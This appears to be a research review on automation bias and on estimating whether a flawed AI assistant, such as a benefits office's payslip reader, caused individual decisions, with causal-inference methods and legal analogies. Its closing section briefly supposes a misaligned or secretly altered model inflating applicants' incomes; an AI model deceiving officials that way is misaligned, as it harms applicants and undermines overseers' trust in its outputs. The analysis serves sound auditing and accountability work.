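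A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been three points off. When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark, and those who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.6 points away. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers, the distance from the fair mark was 0.3 points, or 22 percent, larger with the AI label. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

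The label had a fairly small effect. The experiment had no group that saw a correct mark, so it does not show how much the wrong mark itself influenced teachers, but many teachers failed to correct an error they could have found by counting. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let harsh AI marks stand because they thought the system was competent. That explanation is uncertain because the researchers asked about competence only after the marking, and teachers rated the AI's ability lower than a colleague's.

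### Doctors and wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that compared wrong advice with sound advice on the same cases. Forty-four doctors with 20 hours of training in using AI each diagnosed six invented patients. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, but for half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

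Doctors who received only sound recommendations got the main diagnosis right in 90.5 percent of cases, against 76.1 percent for doctors whose recommendations included errors. The adjusted difference was 18 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10 to 27. Only half the cases contained an error, so if the planted errors did no harm in the other half, the effect in the cases that contained them was probably about twice as large. This is strong evidence that wrong advice can change experts' conclusions even when they know that AI makes mistakes and do not have to use it. But the trial was small, and the answers did not affect any real patients.

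In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 doctors working in dermatology 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. The doctors abandoned their correct answer in 17 of these and kept it in 31.

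The sources seemed to matter a great deal. Doctors kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported the model's wrong answer, but in 23 of 25 when they thought none did. These groups are small. The researchers also did not assign them at random, so doctors who were already unsure may have been more likely to see support in a source. Even so, a benefits assistant that cites page 3 of an applicant's file beside a misread income may be harder to doubt than one that gives only the figure.

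#### Changing the advice without escaping it

People can take advice into account without following it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care doctors to treat hypothetical patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI, which was not a language model, often gave poor advice in these difficult cases. Doctors who saw a single recommended treatment would have made the best choice 31.8 percent of the time if they had always followed it. They made the best choice 56.3 percent of the time, compared with 47.1 percent for doctors without AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

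The poor advice did not lower the average quality of the decisions, but it still affected what doctors chose. Doctors with AI picked the exact treatment it recommended in 26.8 percent of cases, while doctors without AI picked that treatment in 8 percent. This effect was not clearly weaker when the advice was poor. Others chose a little more or less fluid or medication than the AI recommended, and these adjusted plans were often much better.

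A reviewer who looks only for decisions that match the output would miss this kind of influence. Suppose the benefits assistant reports a monthly income of 5,000 euros. The official thinks that looks too high and settles on 3,000, but the payslip shows 1,500. The official has rejected the assistant's figure, but it has still led them to place the applicant above a 2,000 euro limit.

### Why the findings differ

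Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges, who often override them, and that the evidence does not show excessive reliance. In one laboratory experiment they describe, people who saw algorithmic advice changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool appears to have declined over time. But they call this research young. Most of it comes from the United States, and in one earlier review of 22 studies, more than half had a serious risk of bias. They did not search exhaustively, and they left out research on tools that retrieve legal information or draft documents, so their conclusion is weak evidence about an assistant that reads payslips.

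The effects in medicine can be far larger. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
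|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The kind of question may explain part of the difference. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias where a correct answer already exists, as in diagnosing a patient or a mechanical fault, and algorithm aversion where people predict the future. A judge knows that nobody can be sure who will miss a court date and may treat a risk score as one more opinion. An official expects a computer to read a number off a payslip correctly. The benefits assistant is therefore more like the diagnostic tools, although a payslip is much easier to check than a mammogram.

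Radiologists do not always follow the computer. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, so the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists in Dratsch's study had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which may have made them more trusting. A person can also give good predictions too little weight overall and still follow a bad one.

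### What makes people rely on a tool more or less

**Access to the evidence.** People can catch a wrong output only if they have something to compare it with, as Allegheny's staff did. Even then, they rely on the tool more when its output is hard to verify, and Kazim and Tomlinson report that this can happen when a person has only one task. People may also put in less effort when the AI is confident. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found this in an online fact-checking experiment, described in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, although participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall.

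In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues studied 257 medical students making 3,855 diagnoses. The AI's explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 when it was wrong. The students apparently found the explanations persuasive whether or not the AI was right, so an explanation is no substitute for the evidence.

Earlier research links time pressure and complex tasks to greater reliance, and people juggling several tasks may follow a tool they do not much trust. Very easy work can also increase reliance because people stop concentrating. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of more than twelve minutes per patient and the planted errors still misled them, so more time does not fully prevent the problem.

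**Experience of the tool's errors.** People tend to trust an automated system at first and become wary after they see it fail, sometimes so wary that they reject reliable advice. In one experiment that Kazim and Tomlinson describe, explaining why the system might make mistakes restored people's trust even when the system did not deserve it. They also discuss three Dutch studies in which a total of 2,854 people decided whether to renew teachers' contracts. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's, and in the third study civil servants were less likely to follow the algorithm's. The researchers linked this last result to a scandal over an algorithm that the Dutch tax authorities had used to select benefit claims for scrutiny.

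The benefits office's flaw affects only one kind of payslip, so an official might see hundreds of correct figures before seeing a wrong one and have little reason to be suspicious. If a manager warned staff in the fourth month, officials probably checked more carefully afterwards.

Officials have a reason to accept the assistant's figure when they must write a justification or find a supervisor before departing from it. Allegheny's staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop a flagged case, which may partly explain why they investigated more high-risk cases after the tool arrived. But they still dropped about a third of the cases it flagged for mandatory investigation.

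Whether people accept a wrong recommendation can depend on the direction of the error. Greek teachers were more willing to accept a harsh mark from an AI than from a colleague. But De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human calculation errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences. Prejudice can also matter. In the second Dutch study, participants relied more on a low prediction when the teacher had a Moroccan name than when the name was Dutch. An official may likewise give an inflated income figure less scrutiny if they already suspect people like the applicant of hiding money.

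### What an official's signature proves

The trial in Pakistan is a good answer to the benefits office if it argues that its flaw was harmless because an official signed every refusal. Trained doctors made the final diagnosis in that trial, and wrong advice still changed many of their conclusions. But an applicant cannot show that the flaw decided the case just by proving that the official saw a wrong figure. Allegheny's staff saw wrong scores and often departed from them, and an official may have had a separate reason to refuse, such as the applicant's address.

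Comparing the signed decision with the assistant's output is a limited guide to whether the output influenced the decision. The judge in Dane County often agreed with the recommendation but decided much the same way without it, and some of the doctors treating sepsis were influenced by advice they did not follow. The office would learn more from records of whether the official opened the payslip, how often the official corrected the assistant's figures, and what the same official decided in similar claims where the figure was right.

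## How can the AI's effect on a particular decision be estimated?

Experiments on doctors, teachers and judges show that wrong advice can change decisions, but they don't show how often it did so in a particular office or whether it did so for a particular applicant. To find that out, the office has to estimate D(S), the decision its official would have made with a sound output. Some methods need only the old files, while others depend on which cases the flaw happened to affect or require a new experiment.

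### Rerunning the corrected system

The easiest method is to run the old files through the corrected assistant and compare the results with the logged outputs. If the official saw a monthly income of 9,000 euros and the corrected version gives 1,500, the office knows how the flaw changed the output in that case. If the two outputs match, the official saw what a sound assistant would have shown, and the office can normally drop the file from its investigation.

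This assumes that the office still has the documents as they were when the decision was made, and that the corrected version is right. Either assumption can be wrong, because applicants send better scans later, caseworkers update records (as they had in Allegheny County), and a software update can fix one error while adding another. Staff should therefore check some of the new outputs by hand.

Even a perfect rerun can't establish how the official reacted to the AI's output. The number of files in which the flaw changed that output is therefore an upper limit on the number of decisions it changed, and the true number may be far lower.

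### Records from before and after the advice

Some systems make officials enter a provisional decision before they see the AI's output. The office can then calculate the share of first answers that officials change to match the AI's. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AIs, calls this share the "switch fraction". If an official enters "grant", sees a wrong "deny" and then refuses, that is good evidence that the flaw changed the decision, because a sound output would have agreed with the official's first view.

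The record is much less informative when the official was already inclined to refuse before seeing the AI's advice. The wrong "deny" confirmed that view, so there is no switch to count, but a correct "grant" might have made the official look again. Counting only switches would miss these applicants because it compares flawed advice with no advice, whereas the decision effect compares flawed advice with sound advice.

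The method also assumes that officials take the first answer seriously. Those who know that the assistant's answer comes next may enter a guess, and others may defend their first answer simply because they wrote it down. Recording how sure they were helps. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that, in 206 trials where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, more confident participants were less likely to switch (odds ratio 0.58). The analysis covered only 27 people, but it suggests that a hesitant "grant" is weaker evidence than a firm one of what the official would have done.

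Asking officials afterwards whether the AI influenced them is a poor substitute for a record, because an official who sincerely says they never trusted it may still have been influenced by it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of conversational AI advice, measures changes in people's decisions separately from whether they noticed the AI's influence, since either can occur without the other. It mentions radiologists who thought less of identical advice when it was labelled as coming from an AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice.

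### Similar cases that the flaw missed

If the flaw affected some cases but not others like them, the office can compare the results. Maryland's miscalculated sentencing recommendations are an example, though no software was involved. Bushway, Owens and Piehl report in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* that ten percent of the recommendations contained such errors. A judge could therefore receive different recommendations for two similar offenders because of an addition error.

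The recommendations had no detectable effect of their own on sentences for property crimes, perhaps because judges saw so many of those cases. Whether right or wrong, they had more influence on sentences for rarer crimes with complicated rules. Bushway and colleagues also found tentative signs that parole boards later counteracted some of the remaining influence. An office that measures the effect of its flaw on routine claims should not assume the same effect on unusual ones.

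This comparison works only if the flaw affected applicants more or less at random. An addition error may come close to random, but the payslip error does not. The employers that print the total for the year so far may be small firms with irregular hours, and officials might refuse their workers more often even with the right income on file. The office could instead compare applicants with that kind of payslip before and after the assistant was introduced, but it would have to assume that nothing else changed.

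That assumption can also fail. In 2017 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement changed its risk-assessment tool so that it never recommended releasing a detained person. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) reports that releases fell by about half, from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. The sudden drop makes the tool a very plausible cause. But the tool's risk predictions changed at the same time, according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), so nobody can say how much of the drop came from the missing recommendation alone. Flaws often arrive in software updates that also change other things.

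### Cases on either side of a cut-off

Many tools base their advice on whether a score reaches a fixed threshold. A hospital system might send an alert when a patient's risk score reaches 7. Patients who score 6 and 7 should be much alike, so a sudden difference in what happens to them is probably due to the alert. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

The method works only if nothing else changes at the cut-off, but in Kentucky the risk label changed there too. From June 2011, the state recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but made no such recommendation for high-risk ones. Judges could already see the labels "moderate" and "high" before then, so a gap between defendants just below and just above the high-risk line could come from the label as well as the recommendation. Albright therefore measured how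 much the gap had grown since the months before the recommendations began.

Lenient decisions near the line rose by about 40 percent. The new policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, which might explain part of the rise. Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80 percent of cases, and that the effect of the recommendation itself was 30 to 40 percent. An official who sees only a number may therefore react quite differently to the same flaw than one who sees the word "deny".

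To use this method, the benefits office would need a cut-off that belongs to the assistant alone, such as a score above which the assistant marks a claim as suspicious. The legal income limit would not work, because if it is 2,000 euros, refusals should jump there with or without an assistant. The office would also need the old scores, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that offices may have to start collecting those specially. If staff can ignore the advice, a score above the cut-off changes only the chance of a refusal, and the analyst has to allow for that with a "fuzzy" design.

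Scores that change over time create another difficulty, which *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) examines for hospital alerts. Researchers may classify each patient by their highest score during the stay, but an alert can lead to treatment that keeps later scores down. The group that peaked at 7 will then include some patients who would have reached 9 without the alert, so it is no longer comparable with the group that peaked at 6.

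Even when the method works, its result applies to cases near the cutoff and is of little use for assessing an applicant whose recorded income was six times the true one.

### Fresh reviewers

The office can also give old files to officials who know neither the flawed output nor the original decision. If these officials work without AI, their decisions can help to show whether the AI caused the original one. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) defines an AI as having caused a decision if the decision would have been different without the AI in that instance. To estimate the decision effect of a flaw, the officials should instead see the corrected output.

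Officials disagree even when no software is involved, so the office has to mix in some files unaffected by the flaw. Suppose reviewers would grant 35 of 100 claims that officials refused after a wrong output, and 10 of 100 similar claims that officials refused after a correct one. Ordinary disagreement would then explain about 10 of the 35, which suggests that the flaw accounts for about 25.

This method comes closer than the others to providing evidence about a single case. If all five reviewers would grant a claim, the official who refused it probably would have granted it too with the right figure. If they split three to two, the review settles little. The method assumes that the reviewers resemble the official who signed, which is false if that official was unusually strict or generous. It also assumes that the file contains what the official knew, but some details may be missing, such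 as how an applicant sounded on the telephone. The office must also remove from the file everything the flawed output produced, including summaries and draft letters.

Reviewers who have used the assistant for months may be out of practice without it. Wang and Baiocchi define a "skilling effect" as the difference between people who have just lost a tool and people who never had it. A negative effect means people have lost skill, though there is little evidence yet on whether this happens. To learn what unaided officials would have done, the office should include some reviewers who never used the assistant.

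### Withholding advice at random

For future cases, the office can hide the assistant's output from the official in a random selection of claims, much as the court in Dane County did by odd and even case numbers. Because the selection is random, the two groups of claims should not differ systematically. If the system records its advice even when staff do not see it, as Wang and Baiocchi assume, the office can take all the claims where the advice was "deny" and compare the decisions where the official saw it with those where the official did not.

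In a US child protection trial, Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) gave teams of social workers access to a risk score for some of the 4,681 reported families, chosen at random. The teams investigated about as many families with the score as without it, but they chose different ones, and hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among the children whose cases came with the score. An unchanged refusal rate would therefore not prove that an assistant had no effect on decisions.

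To measure a flaw's effect directly, the office would have to show officials wrong outputs at random rather than withhold sound advice. It can't do this to real applicants, but it could use copies of closed files, provided the officials treat the exercise as seriously as their normal work.

#### Reliance changes during the experiment

A trial of a repaired assistant can also be misleading about the months when it was faulty. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model a judge who has a view of each case and follows contrary advice with some probability, which they call responsiveness. In one version of the model, responsiveness falls as the judge sees the tool make more mistakes.

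Suppose an official who has seen an assistant make no mistakes follows its contrary advice 80 percent of the time, and that this rate falls by one percentage point for each percentage point in the assistant's error rate. The official would then follow contrary advice 75 percent of the time from a repaired assistant with a 5 percent error rate, but only 50 percent of the time from a faulty one with a 30 percent error rate. An office that measured the rate only after the repair would overestimate how often its officials had followed the faulty assistant's wrong outputs.

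Raji and Liu applied their model in a simulation to the Dane County data, where the tool's recommendations matched what later happened in about 54 percent of cases. When they made the recommendations more accurate, the measured effect on decisions grew. This result follows from the model and was not observed in real judges. The model also assumes that the judge learns of each mistake before the next decision. Benefits officials rarely find out that an income figure was wrong, so their trust may hardly have fallen during the six months. An office that doesn't know whether its staff had noticed the errors should calculate the result both with and without a fall in trust.

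How often officials see advice can also affect how readily they follow it. People like to be consistent, so an official who sees the assistant's output in only half of all claims may get used to working without it. In another version of Raji and Liu's model, responsiveness is b + a × (the share of cases with advice). If b is 0.3 and a is 0.4, the official follows contrary advice 50 percent of the time in a trial that hides half the outputs, but 70 percent of the time in normal use. If the advice would shift decisions by ρ when everyone followed it, the trial understates its effect by aρ/2. Such a trial can also overstate the effect, because an official who gets too many warnings in normal use may start to ignore them.

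Imai and colleagues looked for signs that one case in Dane County influenced the next and found none. Raji and Liu answer that the test reshuffled the order of the cases but kept the share with advice the same, so it could not have detected the effect of changing that share.

Withholding AI advice on some decisions can also change how much people rely on the advice they do receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people making personal finance decisions AI advice on either all of their decisions or only some of them. The advice was equally good in both groups. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when it was sometimes withheld, while others tended to accept less.

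One remedy is to randomise officials instead of claims, so that some always have the assistant and others never do. Wang and Baiocchi propose adding groups that gain or lose it at different times, which separates the effect of first seeing the advice from the effect of growing used to it. Randomising officials requires many of them and gives less precise results, so a small office may have to accept some bias from randomising claims.

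### The chance that the flaw decided one case

All these comparisons produce figures for groups. To judge one applicant's case, the office needs the probability of necessity. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define it as the chance that an event would not have occurred without a certain cause, given that both occurred. For a refused applicant, it is the chance that the official would have granted the claim if the output had been sound.

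Suppose the office runs its assistant on two servers, and each claim goes to whichever is free. A fault on one server turned "grant" into "deny" for 800 claims, and staff refused 480 of them. The other server correctly displayed "grant" for 800 claims of the same kind, and staff refused 160 of those for their own reasons. The refusal rate with the flaw, a, is 60 percent, and the rate without it, b, is 20 percent.

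With a sound output, staff would have refused about 160 of the 800 affected claims. Even if all 160 are among the 480 refusals, that leaves 320 refusals that the flaw must have caused. So the probability of necessity for a refused claimant is at least 320/480, or two thirds. Tian and Pearl prove the general rule for a cause that strikes as if at random:

(a − b)/a ≤ probability of necessity ≤ the smaller of 1 and (1 − b)/a.

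If a is smaller than b, the lower bound is zero. Here (1 − b)/a is 0.8/0.6, which is more than 1, so the upper bound is 1. With a sound output, staff would have granted 640 of the 800 claims, and those 640 could include all 480 that were refused. The table shows two very different ways to get the same totals.

| Type of claim among the 800 | If the flaw changed as few refusals as possible | If it changed as many as possible |
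|---|---|---|
| Refused with either output | 160 | 0 |
| Refused only because of the wrong "deny" | 320 | 480 |
| Granted only because of the wrong "deny" | 0 | 160 |
| Granted with either output | 320 | 160 |

The last column looks odd because it requires 160 people to have benefited from a wrong "deny". If the office assumes this never happens, only the middle column is possible, and the probability is exactly two thirds. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity.

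Monotonicity is a reasonable assumption here, but not a certain one. A "deny" might send a claim to a supervisor, who phones the applicant for a missing form and grants the claim, while after a "grant" the first official would have noticed the gap and refused. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) point out in *The Probability of Causation* that data can never confirm monotonicity, because nobody sees the same person under both conditions. Totals can also hide a violation. In one of their examples, a treatment raises the overall recovery rate from 18 to 36 percent but lowers it from 24 to 12 percent in half of the patients. The office could at least look for groups of applicants whose refusal rate was lower on the faulty server.

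#### Experienced staff

Now suppose experienced officials handled 200 of the 800 affected claims and refused 50, or 25 percent. They refused 20 percent of similar claims on the sound server. The lower bound for their refusals is (0.25 − 0.20)/0.25, or one fifth. The upper bound is again 1, because 0.80/0.25 is above 1. With monotonicity, the probability is exactly one fifth. The other officials refused 430 of their 600 claims, compared with the 120 expected at a 20 percent refusal rate, so the lower bound for their refusals is 310/430, or about 72 percent.

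If monotonicity holds, the chance that the flaw caused an experienced official's refusal is therefore two-thirds by the office-wide figure and one-fifth by the narrower one. The narrower figure is better because it uses more of what the office knows about the case, but it is based on far fewer claims. With 800 claims on each server, sampling error moves the overall lower bound only between about 61 and 71 percent, but with 200, the difference between 25 and 20 percent could easily be random.

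Further information can also reduce the upper bound. Dawid and colleagues consider a trial in which 30 percent of patients recovered from a headache with aspirin and 12 percent without it, so the probability that aspirin cured a given patient is between 60 and 100 percent. If the aspirin worked entirely through an intermediate step that researchers had measured in other patients, the range could shrink to between 60 and 76 percent. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how to narrow such ranges when the analyst knows only part of the causal process.

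#### When the flaw did not strike at random

If one server mainly handled claims filed at night, its applicants might differ from those on other servers, and the formula would no longer apply. The same problem arises when officials choose whether to open the assistant. Tian and Pearl use invented figures to show how misleading the results of a good experiment can be in such cases.

In one example, 16 of every 1,000 patients died when researchers assigned them a drug, and 14 of every 1,000 died when researchers assigned them no drug. On those figures alone, the drug seems to have caused only one in eight of the deaths among its users. But when patients chose for themselves outside the experiment, 2 of 1,000 users died and 28 of 1,000 non-users did. At the experiment's rate of 14 deaths per 1,000 without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if none had taken it. The 28 non-users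 who died account for all of those deaths, so no user would have died without the drug, and it caused both deaths among users. An office would need data from both an experiment and normal use to make the same correction.

### More likely than not

Even if the office is sure that the flaw caused exactly 320 of the 480 refusals, it can't tell from the comparison which ones, because each claimant went through only one server and got one decision. A larger sample would make the number more precise but wouldn't identify the claimants. For that, the office needs evidence from the individual files, such as a note that the official refused a claim because of the address.

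Courts face the same difficulty in injury cases. Someone with cancer who sues a chemical company usually has to show that the chemical more likely than not caused the illness, but the main evidence may be a study of other people. Lawyers often argue that the claimant meets this standard if exposure more than doubles the risk. The argument relies on the lower bound, which equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk a/b, and is above one half when RR is above 2. On the two servers RR is 3, so the flaw more likely than not caused each of the 480 refusals. For experienced staff RR is 1.25, which is below the threshold of 2.

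Tian and Pearl say that courts have often used this test, and consider it a conservative reading of "more likely than not" if the exposed and unexposed groups are comparable. Following the test also leads to fewer mistakes in both of the cases here. If the office reversed all 480 refusals, it would make 160 mistakes, and if it reversed none it would make 320. For the 50 refusals by experienced staff, assuming monotonicity, reversing all of them would produce 40 mistakes and reversing none would produce 10. But this supports the test only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and reopening a refusal usually does much less harm than leaving a wrong one in place.

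One objection from critics is that courts may read the test backwards. Dawid and colleagues stress that a relative risk below 2 does not show that the probability of causation is below one half, because the formula gives only a minimum. For experienced staff, the probability could be anywhere from one fifth to 1 unless the court accepts monotonicity. On that evidence, the burden of proof would decide the case. A claimant who had to prove that the flaw made the difference would lose, and so would an office that had to prove it did not. Dawid and colleagues sympathize with a judge in this position, who has to rule when the best science can establish only that the probability lies between, for example, 0.4 and 0.8.

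The upper bound can sometimes help an office show, without assuming monotonicity, that the flaw probably made no difference to a given refusal. If staff refused 90 percent of claims with the flaw and 60 percent without it, the probability that the flaw made the difference is between 33 and 44 percent. This works only when the two refusal rates add up to well over 100 percent.

Another objection is that the estimated ratio may be unreliable. *Causality and Association* (2007) discusses a stricter version of the test, which uses the lower end of the confidence interval, and considers what other evidence can add about an individual's risk. The two-server ratio would pass the stricter version because its interval starts at about 2.6, but a ratio of 2.2 from a small sample probably would not.

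More fundamentally, counts of extra cases can miss harm. Tian and Pearl cite the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland, who showed in 1989 that the probability of causation depends on how a cause produces its effect, even when the groups are perfectly comparable. For example, a chemical might cause a cancer ten years earlier than it would otherwise have appeared. A study that counts cancers over a lifetime would find no extra cases, although the patient had lost ten years of health. Similarly, a flaw might cut off someone's benefit in March when a sound decision would have ended it in October. An office that counted terminations at the end of the year would find no extra ones, although the person had lost seven months of payments.

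*From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) concludes that some uncertainty remains even with the best possible data on groups. The figures are still useful. If an office knows that the probability of harm is at least two thirds for one group of claimants and perhaps one fifth for another, it has a good reason to treat the groups differently, even though it can't say who in either group was harmed.

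### When the assistant is a language model

#### Different answers to the same prompt

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so a single run of the corrected version shows an answer it might have given on the day of the decision, but not which answer it would have given. The office should run the corrected version many times on each file.

Suppose the corrected assistant recommends "grant" in 14 of 20 runs on a typical affected claim and "deny" in the other 6. Staff refuse 20 percent of such claims when they see "grant" and 60 percent when they see "deny". With the corrected assistant, they would have refused 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 32 percent of these claims. The lower bound on the probability of necessity falls from two thirds to (60 − 32)/60, or 47 percent. An office that ran the corrected assistant only once and got "grant" would use the higher figure and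 overstate the flaw's effect.

An analyst can also test whether one part of the prompt misled the model, such as an outdated rule in a retrieved document, by removing that part and running the model again. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) treats this as the reference standard for testing what influenced an answer, but describes its limits. An analyst can easily remove a user's suggestion without changing the task, but not the results of a search the model ran partway through or the earlier turns of a long conversation. Each additional item to test requires more reruns, and two items may matter only in combination.

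#### Retired versions and missing logs

If the supplier has withdrawn the version that staff used, the office can only rerun the files on its successor. The successor may differ in many ways besides the flaw, so a changed answer does not prove that the flaw was responsible. If the office still has logs for some claims that the flaw could not have affected, it can rerun those for comparison. If the old and new versions disagree on 15 percent of them, a similar rate of disagreement among the suspect claims is little evidence that the flaw changed the answers.

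Lost logs also weaken the statistics. Suppose the faulty server handled 1,600 claims that deserved a "grant" but gave a wrong "deny" for only half of them, and the office no longer knows which half. Staff refused 480 of the 800 with the wrong output and 160 of the other 800, so the office sees 640 refusals out of 1,600, or 40 percent. The sound server's rate is still 20 percent. The relative risk therefore drops from 3 to 2, and the lower bound from two thirds to exactly one half, which is no longer "more likely than not". The flaw did the same damage whether or not the logs survived, but under a doubling test, 480 people would lose their case because of the office's poor records.

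*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of algorithms in college advising, recommends collecting the algorithm's outputs and descriptions of how advisers used them. For a language model, the office would also need the full prompt, the documents the model retrieved and its version number.

#### Advice that shaped the file

An assistant can influence a case before anyone decides it, by suggesting what to ask the applicant or which documents to request. In the child protection trial, Grimon and Mills analysed the teams' discussion notes and found that access to the score changed what the teams discussed. It seems to have drawn their attention to matters the score did not cover, such as family structure and recent changes at home.

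If the benefits assistant wrongly reported that an applicant had no rent to pay, the official may never have asked for the lease. The stored documents would then not include it, so a rerun or a fresh reviewer using those documents might confirm the refusal, even though a sound assistant would have led the official to evidence that the applicant qualified. An experiment that hides the assistant's output only at the moment of decision would not detect this effect either.

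To measure the assistant's effect, the office has to compare claims handled with the flawed assistant from the first interview with claims handled without it. The two-server comparison does this if each claim stayed on one server throughout. For a single refused applicant, the only way to find out whether the flaw affected the decision may be to ask for the documents that nobody requested the first time.

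## Does it matter whether the flaw was accidental or deliberate?

The benefits office's assistant misread payslips by accident. Suppose instead that a contractor had secretly altered it to overstate certain applicants' incomes, or that the model was misaligned, meaning training had given it a goal its developers never intended. Criminal courts, the FDA and accounting regulators all treat deliberate corruption more strictly than an honest mistake, though none automatically cancels everything the corruption affected.

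### Testimony a prosecutor knows is false

In *Napue v. Illinois* (1959), a witness named Hamer denied that he had been promised anything for his testimony, and the prosecutor knew he was lying. The state court refused to help the defendant because the jury had already heard that somebody was trying to do Hamer a favour. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and said that a conviction obtained through evidence the state knew to be false "must fall".

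Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Glossip v. Oklahoma* (2025), a defendant who shows that prosecutors knowingly used false testimony, or knowingly left it uncorrected, gets a new trial only if the testimony could in any reasonable likelihood have affected the jury's judgment. In effect, the prosecution has to satisfy the *Chapman* test. If prosecutors instead fail to hand over evidence that helps the defense, the defendant normally has to show a reasonable probability of a different result, which is harder.

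Richard Glossip managed an Oklahoma hotel whose owner was beaten to death in 1997. The killer, Justin Sneed, avoided the death penalty by testifying that Glossip had offered him money to commit the murder, and no other direct evidence connected Glossip to it. Sneed also told the jury that he had been given lithium after asking for cold medicine and had never seen a psychiatrist. But a jail psychiatrist had prescribed the lithium for bipolar disorder, and the Supreme Court concluded that the prosecutor knew this.

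The Court ordered a new trial because correcting Sneed's testimony would have shown that he lied under oath. One could argue that another lie made no difference, since the jury already knew that he took lithium and had lied to the police. Two dissenting justices thought judges should consider only whether the subject of the lie mattered.

A lower court had suggested that Sneed was in denial about his illness. The U.S. Supreme Court said his beliefs didn't matter, because the testimony was false and the prosecutor knew it. An AI assistant is more like Sneed than the prosecutor. It may be impossible to know what a model "believed" when it gave a wrong income, but the office can find out when its managers learned that the figures were wrong. If they learned in the fourth month and let officials keep signing refusals until the sixth, the later refusals resemble Glossip's conviction even though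 the flaw was an accident.

### Fraud in one application, and small lies in the accounts

The FDA adopted its policy on wrongful acts after a scandal in the generic drug industry. By July 1991, investigators had found that four FDA employees had taken illegal gratuities and eleven companies had falsified data. Under the FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991), such acts can call "some or all" of a company's submissions into question. The agency then generally stops its scientific review of the questioned applications until it determines whether their data are reliable. If fraud has made an application's data unreliable, the FDA ordinarily rejects the application or moves to withdraw its approval, even if the company offers replacement data. The company has to file a new application, which a senior executive should certify as truthful.

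In *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991), the FDA said that it does not need to find intent before checking a company's data, since a pattern of careless errors can make the data just as unreliable as fraud can. Some commenters on the draft policy objected that fraud in one application should not hold up unrelated ones. The agency replied that in most instances where it had discovered fraud or discrepancies in a firm's applications, further investigation found more in others. But it can limit its checks to a few applications if one person was responsible and could not have affected the rest, and it can keep reviewing important new treatments in the meantime.

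In accounting, a misstatement is not material just because it was deliberate, but SEC staff consider intent potentially significant evidence that it is. Managers who deliberately inflate profit by a small amount presumably believe that investors will care about the difference. A deliberate misstatement may break the law on company records even if it is immaterial, whereas insignificant errors from routine systems generally do not. Auditors who discover a deliberate misstatement may have to reassess the risk of other misstatements, change their tests and consider resigning.

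### Deterrence, trust and undiscovered errors

One reason for this strictness is deterrence. If courts forgave a lie whenever the other evidence looked strong, a prosecutor with a strong case would risk little by letting one stand. Cancelling decisions deters suppliers, contractors and managers, but not a model. It can also hurt the wrong people, such as an applicant who loses a proper grant because of a contractor's tampering. The FDA did not present its policy as a punishment, and said it created no new sanctions.

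A deliberate flaw also undermines trust. SEC staff thought investors would care about any accounting practice that left every earnings figure subject to a margin of error chosen by management. An applicant whose claim went through a rigged assistant has a similar reason to doubt the result, even if the income in their own file is correct.

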